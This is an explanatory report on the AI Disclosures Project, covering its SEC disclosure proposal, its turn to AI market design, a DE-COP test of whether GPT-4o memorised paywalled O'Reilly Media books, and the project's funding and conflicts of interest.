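O'Reilly had published the essay by March 28, 2026, when the blog post *Tim O'Reilly on market design in the age of A.I* (2026) quoted it. In the essay, he moves on from protocols to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to the rules that would produce it. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in the 1960s, saw that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. This also fairly explains what goes wrong with voluntary disclosure, though O'Reilly does not make the connection explicitly.

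O'Reilly's model for a solution is YouTube's Content ID. Music publishers wanted YouTube to remove videos that used their songs without permission. YouTube instead offered to identify the songs and share the advertising money, which gave the publishers a reason to leave the videos up. O'Reilly wants something similar for writers and other experts whose work AI companies use. His list of "missing mechanisms" includes payment systems, registries, and a neutral way for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to find the best service. He also wants markets for "skills", packaged instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job.

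O'Reilly says openly that his company, O'Reilly Media, has a stake in this proposal because it is working out how to sell skills based on its authors' expertise. The company could earn money from a skills market, whereas it would have gained little directly from a disclosure standard. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gives readers a reason to look for support from people who wouldn't profit from it.

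### The return to securities law

The project kept its original proposal while it also worked on protocols. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (October 2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, then still at the SSRC, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to add AI disclosures to the reports that public companies already file.

Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity. A company that judges a cyberattack material to investors must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. Its annual report, the 10-K, must also describe how it manages cyber risks. The SEC had prepared companies for the rule with guidance going back to 2011. Strauss and his coauthors say the rule "seems to have worked", but the source they cite for this is the rule itself, which can't show what happened afterwards.

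For AI they propose:

- SEC guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material, with examples such as a major outage or the loss of an outside model that a product depends on;
- a new 8-K item for AI incidents, such as a model failure that misprices loans;
- a permanent 10-K section on how a company uses AI, who oversees it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it relies on;
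- continued prosecution of fraud and "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI;
- the reversal of parts of the 2012 JOBS Act, which made it easier for large companies to stay private.

The last proposal matters because OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the paper appeared and did not have to file these reports. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to register with the SEC. The JOBS Act raised that number to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or high-income investors, and stopped counting employees paid in stock. A fund that pools money from many people can count as a single shareholder. The paper proposes counting the people behind such funds and capping what a company can raise privately, perhaps at $1 billion, before it has to register.

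To show that investors were missing something, the team collected 7,856 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. A small OpenAI model rated about 67 per cent of the 7,440 filings with enough readable text as positive, 18 per cent as negative and 15 per cent as neutral. Most filings concerned business deals and results, and few mentioned safety. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer to announce good news, but proving it would require knowing how many serious AI incidents these companies had and failed to report.

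The paper keeps only part of O'Reilly's 2023 proposal. It mentions operating metrics, including user numbers and the rates at which a model produces harmful outputs or users trick it into breaking its rules, but companies would use these internally. An unusual change in one of them would lead a company's lawyers to consider whether to file an 8-K, and the company could keep the number itself private. A GAAP for AI, by contrast, might require a chatbot maker to publish its rate of forbidden answers every quarter.

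Relying on materiality also narrows the range of harms that companies would disclose. A harm to users that costs the company nothing may not matter to its investors, and the launch mission had been about such conflicts between profit and safety. Georgiev's point about size also applies, since a failure that would be material at a small firm can be trivial at Alphabet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 9,001 AI incidents, found that 6,771 of them, about three-quarters, involved no AI company or other responsible party registered with the SEC. Changing the JOBS Act would bring some of these incidents within reach of securities law, but the study argues for disclosing harms to the people affected as well as risks to investors. It also suggests having public authorities fine companies for such harms, which would turn them into financial risks that securities law already covers.

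Strauss and his coauthors concede that disclosure will not fix every AI risk. An advantage of their approach is that it uses an existing regulator, with forms and penalties that companies already know. They also suggested that companies report important events more fully in exchange for no longer having to report every quarter. The SEC has since proposed ending the quarterly requirement.

In December 2025 the project's newsletter applied similar questions to Anthropic, which was then exploring a stock market listing. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) asked whether the law would make the company disclose "what actually matters", including its monthly active users. The UCL group had wanted much the same figures from Google and Amazon four years earlier.

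### What happened to the principles

The project appears never to have published the Generally Accepted AI Management Principles. The October 2025 SEC paper, fifteen months after the launch, still describes the project as one that "aims to develop" a framework for them. The SSRC's *Working Papers* page for the project lists studies of AI search, gaps in AI research, and training data, but no principles. By 2026 the project's stated aims no longer included the principles.

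The Sloan Foundation made its 2024 grant "to design, test, and promulgate standards" for disclosing and auditing how AI companies manage their systems. The SEC paper proposes a design for part of this to the regulator, but the design is not a tested standard. O'Reilly's judgement in March 2025 that standardisation was premature and the loss of political interest he described a year later probably explain much of the shortfall. Neither founder has said that the project formally abandoned the principles.

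### The move to Code for Science & Society

Strauss's post at the SSRC ended on January 26, 2026, and he describes the work in his CV as "now being moved out" of the council. He gives no reason, and neither O'Reilly nor the SSRC seems to have given one. The grants Strauss lists for the SSRC period ran until December 1, 2025, so the move came soon after a round of funding ended. The timing may be a coincidence, and it wouldn't explain why the founders went elsewhere.

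Their new host and fiscal sponsor is Code for Science & Society, a US non-profit. A fiscal sponsor receives and administers money for a project that is not itself a legal charity, so that gifts to it are still tax-deductible. Code for Science & Society also promises administrative and strategic support on its *Projects* page. The founders still have the financial arrangement they needed, though their papers no longer carry the name of a century-old research council.

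Code for Science & Society's *AI Disclosures Project* page describes the aim as "participatory, decentralized AI markets", and disclosure now appears there only in the project's name. The project's own home page, *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets*, keeps more of the old argument and still warns that without transparency about operating metrics, nobody will know when AI companies start to turn against their users.

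Most of the project's current work is on market design. From April 27 to May 1, 2026, it brought about 20 people to the Rockefeller Foundation's centre at Bellagio to discuss missing mechanisms for an economy of humans and AI, and on October 23 O'Reilly gave a keynote on the subject at an industry conference in San Jose. In late October the project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* page listed four prototypes at different stages, none of which was a system for reporting how AI companies run their products. The project had launched an initiative for open standards that would let people carry an AI system's "memory" of them from one service to another. It had a prototype for messaging between agents, was still working on a marketplace for skills, and had a concept note for a registry that would help agents find valuable information.

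## Who has worked on the project, and who has paid for it?

The AI Disclosures Project has had a staff of three or four. O'Reilly and Strauss direct it, and in its first year they hired two researchers, Sruly Rosenblat and Isobel Moure. Most of its known funding came from three foundations. A fourth foundation, which O'Reilly heads, has also funded it.

### Staff and collaborators

Rosenblat, who studied computer science at Hunter College, does the technical research. According to the project's first-year review, this included doing the computing for a test of OpenAI's training data and building the dataset behind the "attribution gap" estimates. Moure studied cognitive science and computer science at Barnard College. She led the writing of the July 2025 article on open protocols, worked on the review of AI governance research, and coordinated a weekly roundup for the project's newsletter,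 *Asimov's Addendum*.

Moure also co-wrote the October 2025 paper on SEC disclosure, but by January 2026 the SSRC's staff page listed only O'Reilly, Strauss and Rosenblat. Code for Science & Society listed the same three in July.

Jangho Yang has never appeared on these staff lists but has written with Strauss since at least 2021, first about investment rates in developing economies and later about Big Tech's acquisitions and the earnings of online creators. Yang also wrote the attribution study with the whole staff. The SSRC's list of papers credits two more outsiders, J. Bandy and L. Barclay, with helping O'Reilly and Strauss write a comment on the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2024. The four wanted the law to give independent researchers access to platforms' data.

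The first-year review names several outside groups, most of them concerned with how AI companies use other people's writing. The team joined workshops at Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the free copyright licences. It also took part in Really Simple Licensing, a framework for publishers' licensing terms, and in Microsoft's NLWeb, which lets people ask a website questions in ordinary language. It held continuing discussions with Miso.ai, which builds AI answer services for publishers. Miso.ai also has a commercial relationship with O'Reilly Media and helped it develop a service that answers readers' questions, cites the books it draws on and calculates authors' royalties.

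The AI Disclosures Project's 2026 people page lists three others besides the two directors: Anna Tumadóttir, chief executive of Creative Commons; Erika Augustine, executive director of the David Prize; and Daniel Goroff, a vice president and programme director at the Sloan Foundation. Goroff is listed "ex officio", meaning because of his job at Sloan. That suggests some kind of advisory group, but the project does not seem to have explained what the group does or whether it has a say over the research.

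### Testing OpenAI's models on paywalled books

The project's best-known study illustrates how the team divides its work. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled O'Reilly Media books. O'Reilly proposed the topic and the comparison of free with paywalled text, Rosenblat ran the tests and statistics, and Strauss did the write-up and the policy discussion. They released the paper in April 2025 and have since revised it.

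O'Reilly Media lent the project 34 books, which its researchers cut into 13,962 passages of about 120 words each. The publisher lets anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest. Each book therefore contains both text that OpenAI could have collected from the open web and text that it could have collected there only by getting around a paywall. OpenAI had no licensing agreement with O'Reilly Media.

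The team used DE-COP, a membership inference attack that André Duarte and colleagues published in 2024. Such attacks are statistical tests of whether a model's training data probably included a given text. In DE-COP, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes three paraphrases of a passage from a book. The model under test then has to pick the passage that appears word for word in the book from four options, the original and the three paraphrases. In an example from a book on information security, the original begins "Learn with a community" and one of the paraphrases begins "Join a learning group".

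Models tend to pick certain positions more often, such as answer A, so the team asks each question 24 times, once for every possible order of the options. The share of correct answers is the passage's "guess rate", and a book's score is the average guess rate of its passages.

A good model can often tell human prose from a machine's paraphrase without having seen either before. On books published after its training data ended, GPT-4o picked the original 78 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the smaller GPT-4o Mini, 31 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 per cent for random guessing. Because a high score proves little by itself, the team compared each model's scores on books from before its training cutoff, which it might have seen, with its scores on later books, which it should not have seen.

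They summarised the comparison with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen earlier book scores higher than a randomly chosen later one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For GPT-4o they had 19 earlier books and 5 later ones, or 95 possible pairs. Its AUROC of 0.82 on paywalled text means the earlier book scored higher in about 78 of those pairs.

| Model | Training data ends | Paywalled text (95% interval) | Free text (95% interval) |
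|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

Only GPT-4o's result on paywalled text is clearly better than chance. When the team shuffled the "earlier" and "later" labels at random 5,000 times, 1.4 per cent of the shuffles gave a score that high. The score stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 when the team left out any single book. GPT-4o still scored well above the other two models when Gemma and Qwen, two unrelated models, wrote the paraphrases.

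Another worry is that a model's answers might depend on a book's age, because language and subject matter change over the years. GPT-4o Mini offers a partial check. It has the same cutoff date as the larger model and was given the same quiz, but it recognised almost nothing. However, a smaller model may also retain less of its training data.

Rosenblat and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the main reason to agree is that they had only five later books. They also found that two of the five had partly appeared before the cutoff, because O'Reilly Media sells access to draft chapters. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the two books would score like the earlier ones, so the true separation is probably larger than 0.82. But excluding them leaves only three books for comparison, which is very few for such a serious accusation.

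The contrast between paywalled and free text is even weaker. GPT-4o recognised paywalled text better overall, but when the team compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled passage after it, the free passages scored slightly higher, 0.80 to 0.74, a difference that could easily be chance. Free previews consist largely of chapter introductions, which read differently from the rest of a book, so the overall gap may have nothing to do with the paywall.

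The test also cannot show how OpenAI would have obtained the text. All the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but GPT-4o could also have learned passages from quotations elsewhere online or from text that users had pasted into their queries.

In its first-year review, the project overstated the study's evidence by describing it as showing that "OpenAI increasingly trains its models on non-public copyrighted book material". That claim rests on a difference between two models that also differ in size and design. In the revised paper, the team says more cautiously that recognition is evidence of training but does not establish it.

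### The grants

The Sloan Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the project $650,000 for its time at the SSRC. Strauss lists all three grants in his CV, and they also appear in the funders' own records. Sloan's is in its grants database under *Social Science Research Council*. Omidyar's is in the Omidyar Network Fund's 2024 tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*, and McGovern's is in the list of grants attached to its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024).

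| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (grant G-2024-22642) | $250,000 | To "design, test, and promulgate standards" for disclosing and auditing AI companies' management practices | Sloan Foundation |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | To support the SSRC's "research on artificial intelligence" | Omidyar Network Fund; Strauss |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $150,000 | "AI Commercialization Risks & Disclosures" | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; Strauss |
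| Total | $650,000 | | |

The true total is probably higher. Rosenblat and colleagues also thank the O'Reilly Foundation in their funding statement. Grantable, a site that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists Timothy F. O'Reilly as the foundation's president and shows that the foundation gave the SSRC $250,000 in 2024 for "general support". Impala, a similar site, lists the foundation at the publishing company, as *The O'Reilly Foundation c/o O'Reilly Media Inc*.

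It seems likely, but not certain, that all of that gift went to the project. If so, the project received $900,000 while at the SSRC, and O'Reilly's foundation gave as much as Sloan or Omidyar did. The gift was unusually large for the foundation, which gave away about $310,000 in total that year.

Some other grants involve the same people or organisations but did not pay for the project:

- Omidyar's $475,000 renewal, from July 2022 to June 2024, paid for the earlier research on algorithmic rents at UCL.
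- The Economic Security Project gave $25,000 in 2022 for Strauss and Yang to study Big Tech's acquisitions, and the University of Waterloo administered it.
- McGovern gave the SSRC another $100,000 in 2024 to test whether machine learning could predict violence between intimate partners.
- Omidyar gave Code for Science & Society $305,000 in 2024, but for two other projects that it hosted.

Less is known about the project's funding since the move. Strauss wrote in his March 2026 CV that renewals from Omidyar and McGovern were "in process" and that he was applying to Sloan for a different grant. The people page lists an end date of 2025 for Sloan's support but no end date for the other two, which suggests that Omidyar and McGovern are still funders. The project does not seem to have announced any new amounts.

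The Rockefeller Foundation supported the April 2026 meeting at Bellagio. Strauss lists this support among his grants as a joint award with O'Reilly but gives no amount, so it may have been mainly the use of the conference centre.

### Conflicts of interest

O'Reilly had a financial interest in the result of the OpenAI study. Evidence that OpenAI used his company's paywalled books would help the company in a licensing negotiation or a lawsuit, and the paper recommends formal markets for licensing training data. Rosenblat and colleagues disclose that O'Reilly runs O'Reilly Media and that the O'Reilly Foundation provided part of their funding.

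The team got its data through the same connection. Most earlier studies of this kind used public datasets, which can't be used to tell whether a company got past a paywall. O'Reilly Media could lend complete books, and the team knew exactly where each free preview ended. The team has released its code, numerical results and a copy of the dataset with most of the text removed, so other researchers can check the statistics but would need the books to repeat the quiz.

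To their credit, the team also published the problem with the two draft books and the comparison that undercut their own paywall finding. But O'Reilly helped design the study and co-directs the project that employs Rosenblat, so the analysis was not independent of him, even though they divided the work. A replication by unconnected researchers, with more books and another publisher, would be much more persuasive.

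O'Reilly Media plans to sell skills for AI agents, as O'Reilly acknowledged in his 2026 essay. This is a bigger concern because it bears on what the project chooses to build as well as on a single study. According to the schedule in the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy*, O'Reilly and Miso.ai's co-founder Lucky Gunasekara then led a presentation at Bellagio on "O'Reilly Author skills". In the same session, Rosenblat presented a way to assess the quality of skills.

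The AI Disclosures Project also asks the public for money. In its appeal, *Be a part of our mission*, it says that tax-deductible gifts will help fund, among other things, markets where people can sell skills. The project does not mention in the appeal that a director's company hopes to sell in such a market.

A well-designed skills market could help many authors who have nothing to do with O'Reilly Media, and someone who has spent decades publishing technical experts knows useful things about building one. But a publisher with a large catalogue and an individual expert may want different rules, for instance on how the market ranks skills or what it charges sellers. People without a stake should probably set those rules.

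Goroff's place on the people page is a smaller matter, since funders often follow the projects they pay for, and someone from Sloan could notice if the work drifted from the grant's purpose. But Strauss was applying to Sloan again in March 2026, so it matters whether Goroff has a part in that decision. Neither organisation seems to have addressed this. In February 2026 O'Reilly and Sloan were also among the organisers of Social Science Foo Camp, an invitation-only gathering, along with Microsoft AI and the publisher Sage.

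None of the project's known funders develops AI models, which gives it some independence from the companies it studies, but it does work with some of those companies. Three of the Bellagio participants had posts at Microsoft, and in May the project was planning a meeting of economists with Microsoft Research. The team has also advised several AI labs on open interfaces and on moving an AI system's memory between services. Because that advice is confidential, outsiders cannot compare it with the project's public recommendations.

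The people page lists Sloan, Omidyar and McGovern as funders but leaves out the O'Reilly Foundation, as does Strauss's CV. The omission is awkward for a project about disclosure, because readers of that page would think only outside foundations had paid for the work unless they also read the funding statement at the end of a technical paper.
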